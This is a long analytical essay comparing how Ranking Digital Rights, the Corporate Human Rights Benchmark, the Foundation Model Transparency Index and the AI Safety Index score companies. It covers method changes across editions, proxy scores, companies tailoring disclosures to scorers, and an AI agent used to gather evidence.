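Publishing a draft protects a benchmark against the suspicion that it rewrote the rules to punish or favour someone. Consultation and piloting can also catch unworkable questions before they affect a score. But the process is slow. RDR took 25 months from the start of its revision to the results in February 2021. Companies also learn the questions early and can prepare answers, though few seem to have done so in 2020. RDR published its first drafts almost a year before the September 2020 cutoff, yet only Telefónica and Vodafone had committed to respecting human rights in their use of algorithms by then.

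Stable numbering lets campaigners, investors and researchers follow one subject for years, but it also makes questions easier to add than to remove, so the list grows. In 2023 RDR admitted in *The RDR Standards Story* that its standards "are not easy to quickly grasp". It said that the number of indicators was hard to digest, the calculation of final scores was not always intuitive, and new researchers faced a steep learning curve. RDR had earlier decided to rank platforms and telecommunications companies separately, partly because readers found 26 companies too many to take in at once.

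Scores are also harder to compare because outside groups adapt the index to local conditions. These groups have evaluated more than 200 companies, and some found that the governance questions did not fit small firms with no board of directors. Each adaptation may be sensible, but RDR has struggled to work out how to combine the results.

Both projects have compared editions using only the questions that the two editions share, which takes little work and is usually fair. But this leaves out the newest subjects, which are often the reason for the revision. RDR's comparison of 2019 and 2020 omitted most of what it had just learned about algorithms. The set of shared questions also tends to shrink with each revision, so a comparison across several editions may end up resting on the questions that mattered most at the beginning. It would be stricter to score the same documents in full under both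 the old and the new method for one edition. Readers would then see exactly how much the new method changed each company's score, but the scorers would have to do much of their work twice.

Of these techniques, only re-scoring old answers deals with changes in judgement. It requires the scorers to have kept the old documents. It also gives a company two scores for 2022, the one RDR published at the time and the one it now uses for comparison. This is a minor drawback if RDR publishes both and explains the difference.

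RDR also tries to prevent unexplained changes in scores. In 2020, according to Ranking Digital Rights, researchers began with the previous edition's answers and checked whether the company's policy had changed. This makes it less likely that two researchers will score the same unchanged page differently. It also makes old mistakes harder to catch, since a researcher who sees last year's "yes" may not look as hard for a reason to change it.

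Another option is to leave the index alone and cover new subjects separately. RDR has kept its questions about algorithms since 2020, so they now form their own series. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Signal vs Noise*, there are 36 of them across 10 indicators. But RDR wrote them before generative AI became a mass product. In 2023 it announced a separate scorecard for generative AI and a revision of the whole method. It ranked platforms in 2025 and telecommunications companies in 2026 on the existing indicators, and its 2026 statement still described the generative AI work as a new programme to come. This kept the old series intact but left generative AI, the subject that had changed most since 2020, without its own ranking.

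## Whether a high score means better conduct

Scores can be comparable between editions and still reveal little about how a company behaves. Treating a high score as a sign of good conduct assumes that companies describe their practices fairly and that scorers read those descriptions correctly. The benchmarks also rely on the belief that pressure to score well improves practice, which could be true even if the scores measure conduct poorly.

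### The 2025 and 2026 results

Microsoft led RDR's 2025 index of 14 platforms with 50%, the same score as in 2022. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, this was the third time in a row that no company had scored above 50%. Ten of the 13 companies that RDR also covered in 2022 improved their scores, but RDR put the gains of Amazon, Yandex, Kakao and Meta at only about a point each. Apple lost 0.27 points, VK 2.08 and X 14.62, which took X from first place to seventh.

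Microsoft's 50% means roughly that it has published half of what RDR asks for on the subjects in the index. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* quotes RDR's finding that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have developed tools for war. No indicator covers that work, because RDR's indicators deal with users' privacy and expression.

In the CHRB's 2026 results, most companies improved but nearly one in four got worse, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA benchmarks find fewer than 10% of world's most influential companies assess* (2026). Car makers improved the most but still had the lowest scores. Only one company in ten assessed how harm to people relates to its business model.

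Cole compared these results with two other benchmarks and found the same gap between policy and practice in all three. KnowTheChain, which Cole's employer runs, scored 45 food and drink companies on their efforts against forced labour. American companies averaged 17 out of 100. They led on commitment and governance but scored below the global average on purchasing practices and remedy. Coca-Cola, Nordstrom and Intel were among the companies that failed CHRB elements on putting policies into practice. In the Alliance's Social Benchmark of 2,000 companies, fewer than 7% identified, assessed and acted on human rights risks in their supply chains, and fewer than 5% paid a living wage.

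These benchmarks mostly compare what companies publish about their policies with what they publish about their practices, so unreported good practice may account for part of the gap between the two. This probably makes little difference for wages, since paying well reflects well on a company and few would leave it unreported. It matters more for routine work, such as following up complaints, which many companies may do but not think to report.

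*Documenting business respect for human rights* (Khardine 2020), a study for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, scored 20 of Denmark's largest companies on the CHRB's 13 core indicators, using only what the companies had published. All 20 had a public commitment to respect human rights, and 18 had an explicit commitment on workers' rights. But none fully documented that it met the UN Guiding Principles, and every company scored zero on at least one indicator. Scores ranged from 21% to 63%, with an average of 40%.

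The Danish companies lost most of their points on due diligence, where they averaged 3 out of 12. Sixteen scored zero on tracking whether their actions worked. Twelve had not committed to remedy harm, and only three published anything about harm they had remedied. Khardine calls the scores "merely a proxy" for performance, so the study shows that no company could demonstrate full compliance from its own documents.

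### What companies leave out

Companies have little reason to publish their failures. Khardine cites a 2020 report by the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, which found that six of Denmark's nine largest energy, food and textile companies had not reported controversial cases or how they handled them. The Alliance's 2026 results suggest that technology companies are also selective. Of the major ones, 38% publish ethical principles for AI, but none publishes the results of its human rights impact assessments.

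A company can also bring its published policies closer to its conduct by weakening the policies. Global Voices points to Meta, which ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, and YouTube, which removed "gender identity" from its hate speech policy. It suggests that such companies may be rewriting their policies to justify what they already do. Doing so does not necessarily lower a company's disclosure score.

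Falls in a score may therefore be better evidence of conduct than rises. A company gains points for adopting a good policy on paper whether or not anyone follows it, but few companies delete a flattering statement that is still true. X lost points when it stopped describing its oversight of human rights, and the lower score matched a real change inside the company. Global Voices quotes RDR's report that X had eliminated its human rights team. But a score can also fall for other reasons, as when Google lost credit on encryption only because a blog post had become too old to count.

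### How much the scorers' readings vary

Even honest disclosure produces a misleading score if researchers misread it. RDR and the CHRB both have a second person check the answers and let companies point out mistakes, which should catch most obvious errors. Neither check shows how often two trained researchers would independently reach the same answer. A benchmark could have separate teams score the same ten companies, then publish how often they agreed.

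Khardine warns that desk research always leaves an "interpretive margin" and advises readers to look at general trends rather than small differences. For example, the Danish average was 40%, and the average in a similar study of 20 German companies was 42%. With 26 points available, that difference is about half a point per company, the smallest step on the scale for a single indicator, and could easily come from the scorers' interpretation. The average for 22 Irish companies was 14%, and a gap that large is very unlikely to come from interpretation.

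A reader can put some weight on the difference between a company near the top of a ranking and one near the bottom, but very little on the difference between companies ranked next to each other. Careful reading also can't correct for false statements in a company's documents. If a company describes a complaints channel that nobody answers, two researchers may still agree that the company meets the element.

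### Scoring the response to serious allegations

The CHRB has tried to measure conduct more directly by scoring how companies respond to allegations of serious harm. This theme carried 20% of the total score in the 2020 method. It is the only part of the benchmark that uses outside sources, such as news reports and campaign groups' findings, to decide which allegations a company is scored on.

The 2024 method keeps the theme as area G, still weighted at 20%. The World Benchmarking Alliance includes an allegation only if it is severe, concerns human rights, names the company, and is no more than three years old, unless someone has renewed it. It must also come from an external source covered by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre or the UN human rights office's complaints mechanism. The thresholds are high. An accident at a company's own site, for example, normally qualifies if at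 least five people are killed or seriously injured (ten at a supplier's site) and there are claims that the company neglected safety.

| Indicator | What earns credit |
|---|---|
| G01 Public response | The company replied publicly; the reply covers each part of the allegation in detail |
| G02 Investigation and action | It talked to the affected people about the causes; it identified a cause or showed that it was not involved; it improved its systems; it described how those people's views shaped the changes |
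| G03 Remedy | It provided remedy; it has evidence that the affected people found the remedy satisfactory; it has evidence that it delivered what was agreed |

The researchers don't try to decide whether the allegation is true. If a company gives detailed evidence that no harm occurred or that it had no link to those responsible, the elements on changes to its systems and on remedy no longer apply, and its score comes from the others. This is fair to a company facing a false accusation. But except in sensitive cases, the researchers assess the response using the company's own sources, so a company that argues its innocence well could score 100 even if no outside body has cleared it.

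Many companies face no qualifying allegation and receive a proxy score equal to the average of their scores in the other areas. For example, a company with no such allegation that scores 60 in all six other areas would also score 60 for allegations.

| Company | What happened | Area G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No qualifying allegation | 60 (proxy) | 60 |
| B | One allegation; it issued a brief public denial and did nothing else | 16.7 | 51.3 |
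| C | One allegation; it replied in full, talked to the workers, found the cause and provided remedy | 61.1 | 60.2 |

Company A gets 12 of its 60 points from the proxy, although nobody has observed how it responds to harm. Its suppliers may treat workers well, or they may operate where no union or journalist can investigate. The Alliance accepts that violations may have occurred on an issue even when no allegations are recorded. Company C, which dealt with the problem fairly seriously, scores only 0.2 points more than A.

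Few real companies do as well as Company C. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, companies in the 2022 and 2023 editions acknowledged 76% of the allegations. They provided remedy in 16% of cases, and they both talked to the affected people and identified the causes in only 5%. A company with good policies therefore usually loses points if someone investigates it. Using the proxy means assuming that a company would respond to harm as well as it writes policies, and these figures suggest that this assumption is too generous to companies with high scores elsewhere.

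The obvious alternatives to the proxy are no better. Giving full marks to companies without allegations would reward a lack of scrutiny even more than the proxy does, and giving them zero would penalize companies that had harmed nobody. Leaving area G out of their totals would have nearly the same effect as the proxy. The simplest improvement would be to mark every proxy score clearly and publish a second total without area G, so readers could compare A, B and C on the evidence available for all three.

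Under an earlier version of the rules, described in Wikirate's *CHRB E.1. Public response to human rights violation incident 6*, a company with an allegation could not score more on this theme than its average on the others. Even its best response could only bring it level with a company that had no allegation. The 2024 rules for area G have no such cap, which is why Company C can come out slightly ahead. A weak company can also benefit. If it scored 20 everywhere else and published a detailed reply to an allegation but did nothing more, it would get 33.3 for area G and 22.7 in total, compared with 20 if nobody had accused it. Removing the cap gives companies a reason to provide remedy, but it also slightly rewards good public relations.

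None of this affected the 2026 scores, because the Alliance left area G out of that edition. That removed the strange effects of the proxy, but it also removed all information from newspapers, unions and campaigners, so a company could have faced a major scandal in 2025 without losing points for it.

### Rio Tinto and Juukan Gorge

Rio Tinto is the best-known example of why a high score may not mean good conduct. In 2019 the mining company scored 76% on the CHRB, the highest of any company in mining, oil and gas, according to SBS's *Aboriginal groups call for Rio Tinto to be stripped of human rights*. On 24 May 2020 it destroyed a 46,000-year-old Aboriginal heritage site at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia. London Mining Network's *Aboriginal & human rights org's call on CHRB to strip Rio Tinto* (2020) reported in July that 35 Aboriginal, Torres Strait Islander and human rights organisations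 had asked the CHRB to remove the company's status as a leader.

The CHRB kept the score and attached a statement. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *CHRB response to the destruction of a 46,000-year-old Aboriginal heritage site*, it accepted that it would be "misleading not to reference this severe impact" beside the results. The year before, it had gone further with another mining company, suspending Vale from the benchmark after the Brumadinho dam disaster in Brazil.

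The CHRB's 2019 score was based on documents from before the explosion, so it couldn't have taken the explosion into account. One case also can't show that high scorers behave no better than others on average. But it does show that a company can score 76% and still cause severe harm of the kind the benchmark is supposed to cover.

The current wording of an indicator on Indigenous peoples helps explain how this can happen. Under the 2024 method, a mining company can earn credit by committing to obtain Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent, and by giving its most recent example of either obtaining consent or deciding not to go ahead. A company could honestly meet both requirements with a well-run project in one place while ignoring objections in another. Requiring the most recent example makes it harder to pick a flattering case, but the indicator still covers only successes.

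### Whether pressure to score well changes practice

The table shows the share of companies that met each requirement in their first and latest assessments, based on the Alliance's review of the 2018 to 2023 editions.

| Requirement | First | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the UN Guiding Principles or the OECD guidelines | 26% | 44% |
| Commits to remedy harm | 16% | 30% |
| Lets supply chain workers raise complaints | 48% | 68% |
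| Identifies human rights risks in its own operations | 30% | 42% |
| Acts on its main risks in its own operations | 16% | 18% |
| Acts on its main risks in its supply chain | 16% | 16% |
| Explains details such as how long it takes to answer complaints | 20% | 14% |

Companies became much more likely to make commitments and somewhat more likely to look for problems, but hardly more likely to show that they had done anything about them. The main exception is better access to complaints channels, which may be a real gain for workers, though companies explain less about what will happen to a complaint. Purchasing changed even less. Of 181 companies assessed on whether they avoid late payments, last-minute changes and similar pressure on suppliers, 158 showed no evidence of responsible purchasing in their latest assessment.

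The Alliance found that companies that improved most at embedding human rights in their management, for example through training and clear responsibilities, also tended to improve in other areas. Improvement in embedding accounted for 47% of the variation in improvement elsewhere. The Alliance concludes that embedding drives wider progress. That may be true, but the same researchers scored both from the same documents. Companies could therefore raise their scores in every area at once by writing better reports, and the statistics would look much the same.

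The review also gives evidence that laws matter. Among companies in countries with mandatory human rights due diligence laws, the share that acted on supply chain risks rose by 11 percentage points to 29%, while elsewhere it fell to 14%. Japanese companies more than doubled their due diligence steps, which the Alliance attributes to government guidelines published in 2022. RDR similarly traces much of the improvement at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to China's three-year crackdown on technology companies and to pressure from international investors.

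These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a law, because countries that pass such laws may also have stronger unions, more critical newspapers or more willing companies. But they do make it hard to credit the benchmark alone for any improvement, because the CHRB had scored all the companies in the review, including those that got worse. If being scored were enough to change practice, the difference between countries should have been smaller.

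Ranking Digital Rights' own account, *10 Years of RDR*, reports that all 12 telecommunications companies and all but one of the platforms improved their disclosure or policies in 2022, and that Telefónica and MTN have used its indicators as a roadmap. Most of this concerns published policy. Its strongest example of a change in practice is Google's decision to end FLoC, an ad-targeting project. RDR says a shareholder proposal based on its work helped inform that decision, but FLoC had many other critics, so it is hard to tell how much the proposal contributed.

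### Writing to the test

Once scorers publish their questions, a company can write its policies to fit them. Some companies say the rankings influence what they write. The chocolate maker Hershey told the Alliance that in 2023 it reviewed gaps in its human rights work, including those "identified by raters and rankers", and revised several policies as a result. The revisions may reflect an effort to improve its conduct, as the benchmark intends, or only an attempt to raise its score, and an outsider can't tell which from the policies alone.

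In the table above, scores on the easiest items, such as naming the UN Guiding Principles in a policy, rose quickly, while scores on the harder ones barely moved. One would expect this pattern if many companies were writing policies to score well, but also if they were sincere and started with the easy steps. Later action helps distinguish these explanations, because a company that adopted a policy in 2018 and still had no evidence of acting on it in 2023 had enough time to do more.

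RDR and the CHRB reply that they want companies to follow the questions. The CHRB describes its method as a "road map" for putting the UN Guiding Principles into practice, and RDR holds that transparency is the first step towards accountability. This reply is convincing when a company has to act to earn the point. For example, a company normally has to set up a complaints channel in workers' own languages before it can describe one, and a union can call the number to check. The reply is much weaker when a company can earn the point by writing a sentence, though the CHRB limits this gain by giving policy commitments only 5% of the total in its full method.

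In *The politics of internet freedom rankings*, Lokot and Wijermars (2023) raise a related concern about the people who design rankings. They compared the funding, methods and public presentation of seven rankings published between 2002 and 2020. They describe RDR as a "coach" as well as a "referee", because it recommends specific improvements to the companies it scores. They note that, unlike many other ranking coaches, RDR does not do this for commercial gain. The article discloses that Lokot contributed research to RDR's index from 2017 to 2021.

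Scoring companies while trying to influence them is awkward but defensible. A benchmark that advertises its influence benefits when scores rise, which gives its staff a reason to score generously. RDR reduces this risk by publishing its answers and evidence, so anyone can check whether it has been generous. Lokot and Wijermars found that rankings tend to publicly emphasise rises and falls in scores, although changes in their methods make those movements hard to interpret. This makes it more likely that news reports will present a company's better policy wording as better conduct.

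### The missing comparison with outside evidence

There is little evidence on whether scores predict conduct. Khardine compared companies' documents with the CHRB's indicators. Lokot and Wijermars examined how rankings gain authority and did not try to validate the scores. The Alliance's review compared companies' earlier and later disclosure. None of the three compared scores with court judgments, regulators' findings or conditions at particular workplaces.

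The CHRB has some of the material for such a study. Since 2018 it has assessed responses to 870 serious allegations, but its review breaks these down mainly by industry and type of harm, not by the accused company's score. Researchers could check whether companies that scored high on policies and due diligence in 2018 faced fewer substantiated allegations over the following five years. They could also check whether high scorers were more likely to provide remedy, which would be a fairer test of the proxy score.

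A simple count of allegations would mislead researchers. Large consumer brands have the staff to write good policies and also attract the most attention from journalists, so high scorers might face more allegations even if they treated people better. Researchers would need to compare companies of similar size and fame in the same industry. A more expensive design would avoid the problem by interviewing workers at randomly chosen suppliers of both high- and low-scoring companies, without waiting for anyone to complain.

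## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower aim than the human rights benchmarks. It grades AI developers only on how much they publish about their foundation models, which are large models trained on enormous amounts of data and usable for many different tasks. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton released editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

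*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) cites RDR's index and the UN's Human Development Index as "iconic examples" of composite indices, which are standard in social science but rare in AI. The paper also notes, drawing on literature that includes an OECD handbook, that such indices can be "reductive and overly subjective" because researchers decide which indicators to include and how to weight and grade them. To address this, the team published every score with its source and a written justification, so that readers can dispute any of these decisions.

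Most of the 2023 procedure resembles RDR's. The researchers counted only what developers had published themselves by 15 September 2023, gave no credit for vague statements, and let companies contest draft scores by pointing to public documents. The scoring is much simpler than RDR's. Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point, not divided into elements and with no partial credit. Bommasani and colleagues argued that yes-or-no scoring leaves less room for subjective judgement, but conceded that it can lose valuable information.

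In 2023, 32 indicators covered the "upstream" resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 35 covered its "downstream" distribution and use. The researchers compiled the indicators from academic research and public debate. They judge each developer on its flagship model, such as GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2023.

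The index also rewards frankness more consistently than RDR does. A developer generally earns the point if it states plainly that it does not do something. Under the 2023 rules, it could earn the point on labour protections by reporting that it gave its data labellers none, and the point on wages by reporting that it did not pay them. A few indicators reward a practice, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download. Otherwise the score measures openness, so readers have to check the disclosures to learn whether workers were treated well.

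### From a definition to a score

To earn the point for the compute hardware indicator, a developer must disclose the type and number of chips it used to build its model. The number needs only one significant figure, so "800 NVIDIA H100 GPUs" would pass. A developer that names only the chips it generally uses does not earn the point. In 2023, only Hugging Face and Stability AI earned it.

In 2024, Meta disclosed both the type and number of chips, 16,000 Nvidia A100s. For its 2025 flagship, Llama 4, it instead reported 7.38 million hours of use on H100 chips. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists this as a regression because Meta no longer gave the number of chips. That number can't be worked out from chip-hours alone, since a million chip-hours could mean 1,000 chips running for six weeks or 10,000 running for four days. But the new figure arguably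 reveals more about the scale of the training than a chip count does, and an RDR researcher might have answered "partial".

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, also became less precise about its hardware. In 2024 it reported 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google chips, and in 2025 "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. Its score did not change because the less precise answer still met the threshold.

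Two researchers score every indicator independently, then discuss any disagreements until they settle on one answer. Before discussion, they agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 answers in 2023 and 89.4% of 1,300 answers in 2025. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 in 2023, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The 2025 rate still leaves about 11 initial disagreements per company. Discussion presumably settled most of them correctly, but Google and Amazon finished only two points apart that year, so a few errors could have changed their order.

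### Three editions

In 2023 the researchers searched public sources for information on ten developers. The average score was 37 out of 100, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. 82 indicators were each met by at least one developer, which the researchers took as evidence that most of the disclosures were feasible. All ten companies replied to their draft scores. Eight contested an average of almost nine scores each and gained an average of 1.25 points.

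For 2024 the researchers asked the companies to report on themselves. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) had already provided a sample report, which combined entries from nine developers because no single one disclosed enough. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers and 14 submitted reports. On the same 100 indicators, the average score rose to 58. The upstream domain improved most, from 22.5% to 46%.

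Participation fell sharply in 2025. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports. One of the others said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers that year all sold to businesses. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six companies they considered too important to leave out.

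Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. The average score fell to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The table covers eight of the nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The ninth, AI21 Labs, scored 25 in 2023, slightly above 66 in 2024, and 66 in 2025.

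| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | Researchers |

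### Why the average rose

The change of procedure prompted most of the rise from 37 to 58 by leading companies to disclose more. Wan and colleagues report that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each in their 2024 reports. If all of it had earned points, it would account for almost 17 of the 21 points gained. New information made up about half of the scores of AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

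Outsiders had wanted some of this information for years. In 2023 no developer earned the point for disclosing how much computation it used to build its model, but in 2024 several gave a figure for the first time. Other points were easier to earn. Several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, which can earn credit under the rule on plain denials.

The gains were also uneven. Of the six companies in all three editions, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had scored lowest in 2023, account for about 70% of the total improvement, while OpenAI gained one point.

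### Why the average fell

Much of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from scoring different companies. In 2024 the researchers scored only companies that had submitted reports. In 2025 they added reluctant ones, including four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged more than 60.

The fairest comparison uses the nine companies in both editions. Their average in 2025 was:

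(95 + 72 + 66 + 46 + 41 + 39 + 35 + 31 + 18) ÷ 9 = 49.2

Their average in 2024 was about 55, so it fell by 5 or 6 points, about a third of the headline drop. Another check is to apply the 2024 rule to 2025 and count only the companies that wrote their own reports. Those companies averaged 54, four points below the overall 2024 average of 58.

Even within the nine-company average, scores moved in opposite directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven lost about 14 on average. Part of that loss comes from stricter indicators. In 2023 a developer earned separate points for disclosing its model's input types, output types, components, size and architecture. The 2025 index combines all five in one indicator. OpenAI earned half the points for basic facts about its model in 2023 and none in the corresponding part of the 2025 index, although it still told customers that its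 models accept text and images.

The researchers made some indicators stricter and others easier. A developer could previously earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, however broad, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. For data sources, it need only name the five largest for each type of data, and it can earn a point by explaining that a supplier holds the missing information or that a contract forbids disclosure. RDR is harsher, since a company there can lose points even when the law requires secrecy.

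Companies also stopped disclosing some information they had previously published. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data, its training compute or its carbon emissions. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped listing the model behaviours it permits and prohibits. Mistral's case is more mixed. Its 2024 flagship model had downloadable weights and its 2025 one did not, but Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024, while the researchers wrote the 2025 one.

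Wan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in indicators, companies, reporting methods and models may all have contributed to the fall from 58 to 41. They compare the nine returning companies separately and use the nine unchanged indicators to trace what individual companies stopped or started disclosing. But they did not also score the 2025 documents under the old indicators, so nobody can separate the effect of stricter questions from that of greater secrecy. Stanford HAI's public announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), oversimplifies the result. Some companies did stop disclosing information, and most of the returning companies scored lower, but the 17-point drop greatly exaggerates the change.

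Wan and colleagues explain the differences between companies more convincingly, concluding that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. Lawsuits over copyright and competition over computing power give every developer a reason to be secretive, yet IBM earned all 34 upstream points and Mistral none. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

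IBM's choice may also have been easier. It put the total cost of its flagship model at about $10 million, and its customers are businesses that want to know how their supplier built the product. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. The index therefore shows that full disclosure is possible, but not that it would be as easy for Google or OpenAI as it was for IBM.

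### AI agents as searchers

For the six companies that wrote no report, the researchers searched for evidence themselves and ran an AI agent, which they built on Anthropic's Claude 4, on the same task. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches, restricted to the company's own sites and accounts, and read any PDFs it found. It returned its evidence, a list of what was missing, a justification and a proposed score. The researchers used the evidence but set all the published scores themselves.

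On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It did best on the downstream indicators, probably because the evidence was scattered over many pages. It was weaker on upstream indicators, where a searcher has to read a few technical documents closely. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and the researchers needed expert knowledge to identify these.

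This test is also useful for judging desk research. Expert searchers spent weeks on six companies and still overlooked relevant material on about one indicator in eight, though not all of it would have changed a score. RDR and the CHRB rely on the same kind of search, and an agent could look for what their scorers missed about companies that never reply to a draft. The agent's error rates come from a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably miss less.

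Anthropic was one of the six companies, so its own model was collecting evidence about it. The agent showed no sign of favouring the company. It found extra information on 13 indicators and missed information on nine, close to its average for the group. A benchmark that relied more heavily on such an agent should still use models from more than one developer.

### Submitted reports and public evidence

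Since 2024, the transparency index has let companies explain their practices directly to the scorers, but an explanation counts only because the researchers publish it in the company's report. This compromise between RDR's public-evidence rule and private explanations lets a company earn a point without first updating its own website, much as companies once could through the CHRB's Disclosure Platform.

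Companies can still respond after they receive their first scores. In 2025, the average company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, compared with 1.25 points in 2023. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Almost a quarter of the average final score therefore came from these responses. Much of this information might have stayed private if companies could only point to documents that were already public.

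The drawback is that scores now depend partly on a company's willingness to write its own report. Companies that did so in 2025 averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned points. Some of the information these indicators cover, such as how a developer organises its staff, is unlikely to be public unless someone asks for it.

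Part of the gap exists because the more open companies were also the ones that volunteered to write their own reports. Wan and colleagues tested this on six indicators for which the evidence has to be public anyway, such as terms of use and downloadable weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. The gap between their total scores is much larger, which suggests that the reporting method also matters. A ranking that lists both groups together, as this one does, partly ranks companies by whether they wrote their own reports.

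Submitted reports also make it easier for developers to tailor their disclosures to the scorers. In 2025 the researchers supplied an example of a good disclosure for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's entries copied the format of these examples. The shared format makes reports easier to compare, and a developer has to know its training costs to report them. But outsiders cannot check the $10 million training cost that IBM reported.

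RDR's rule is the better basis for a ranking because it treats companies alike whether or not they cooperate. Submitted reports are better at revealing facts that outsiders could not find. An index could get both benefits by publishing two scores, one based on what was public at the cutoff date and another that also counts the company's report. The difference between the scores would show how much the company disclosed only because it was asked.

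The index has closer ties to companies than RDR allows itself. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index, and its parent institute have partnerships with several of the companies scored, including Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not affect the research. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and took no further part in the project. The researchers disclose all this in detail, and readers can check IBM's 95 points one by one. Even so, the partnership with IBM, the top scorer, raises the kind of doubt that RDR's funding rule is meant to prevent.

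### Safety indicators and the next edition

The index covers AI safety only in part. An indicator added in 2025 gives a point for disclosing risk thresholds, the levels at which a developer considers a risk unacceptable or in need of extra safeguards. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point, which doesn't depend on how strict the thresholds are. Only four companies evaluated their flagship model's risks before release and published the results at release, and only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Together, these three indicators account for 3 of the index's 100 points.

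Wan and colleagues expected developers to be more open about training data in the next edition, because the EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of it. The team had aligned its data indicators with the EU's template for that summary. In July 2026 the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest.

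## Expert grades and rubrics for AI companies' safety policies

Safety is a small part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so people who care mainly about safety have built their own grading tools. One project has a panel of experts read evidence and award letter grades. Others score safety frameworks or public promises against fixed criteria, much as RDR and the CHRB do with company policies.

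### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. The July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains to grade Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

| Domain | Indicators | Example |
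|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts tested the model before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety benchmarks |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company turns its limits on risk into measurable thresholds |
| Existential safety | 4 | Its strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | The quality of its whistleblowing policy |
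| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

The institute describes its indicators as "a collection of facts about the companies", and the reviewers do not grade them individually. RDR and the CHRB use the term more strictly, for a standard that a company can meet or miss.

The institute's staff gathered the facts up to 3 June 2026 and arranged them in grading sheets. The sheet on dangerous capability evaluations, for example, defines the subject, explains why it matters, and summarises the standards in the EU's code of practice and three American state laws. It then sets out what each company has published about testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The biology entry for Anthropic lists five types of test, including trials with nine biology experts and two chemists, while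 the entry for DeepSeek reads "Not Mentioned".

Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. Most are professors of computer science or AI governance, and one runs a youth-led campaign group. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The sheets describe an absolute standard for each grade, so all nine companies could in principle get an A. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

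No fixed rule links an indicator to a score, so a company cannot predict how much reviewers will reward it for starting human uplift trials, which measure how far a model helps people cause harm. Under RDR's method, a company that publishes a retention period for every type of data can work out its score in advance. Each domain does have a fixed weight of one sixth of the total, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing. In RDR's index, the category with more indicators would count for more.

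### What the published grades leave out

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagree. A company would get a C if two reviewers gave it A- and D-, or if they gave it C+ and C.

Readers can't recalculate the total scores from the published grades either. The report uses a 13-step American grading scale, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F, and appears to round averages down to the next grade. Mistral's grades are five Fs and a D-, which would average 0.7 ÷ 6, or 0.12, but its published score is 0.33. So at least one reviewer must have given Mistral better than an F in a domain where the scorecard shows an F.

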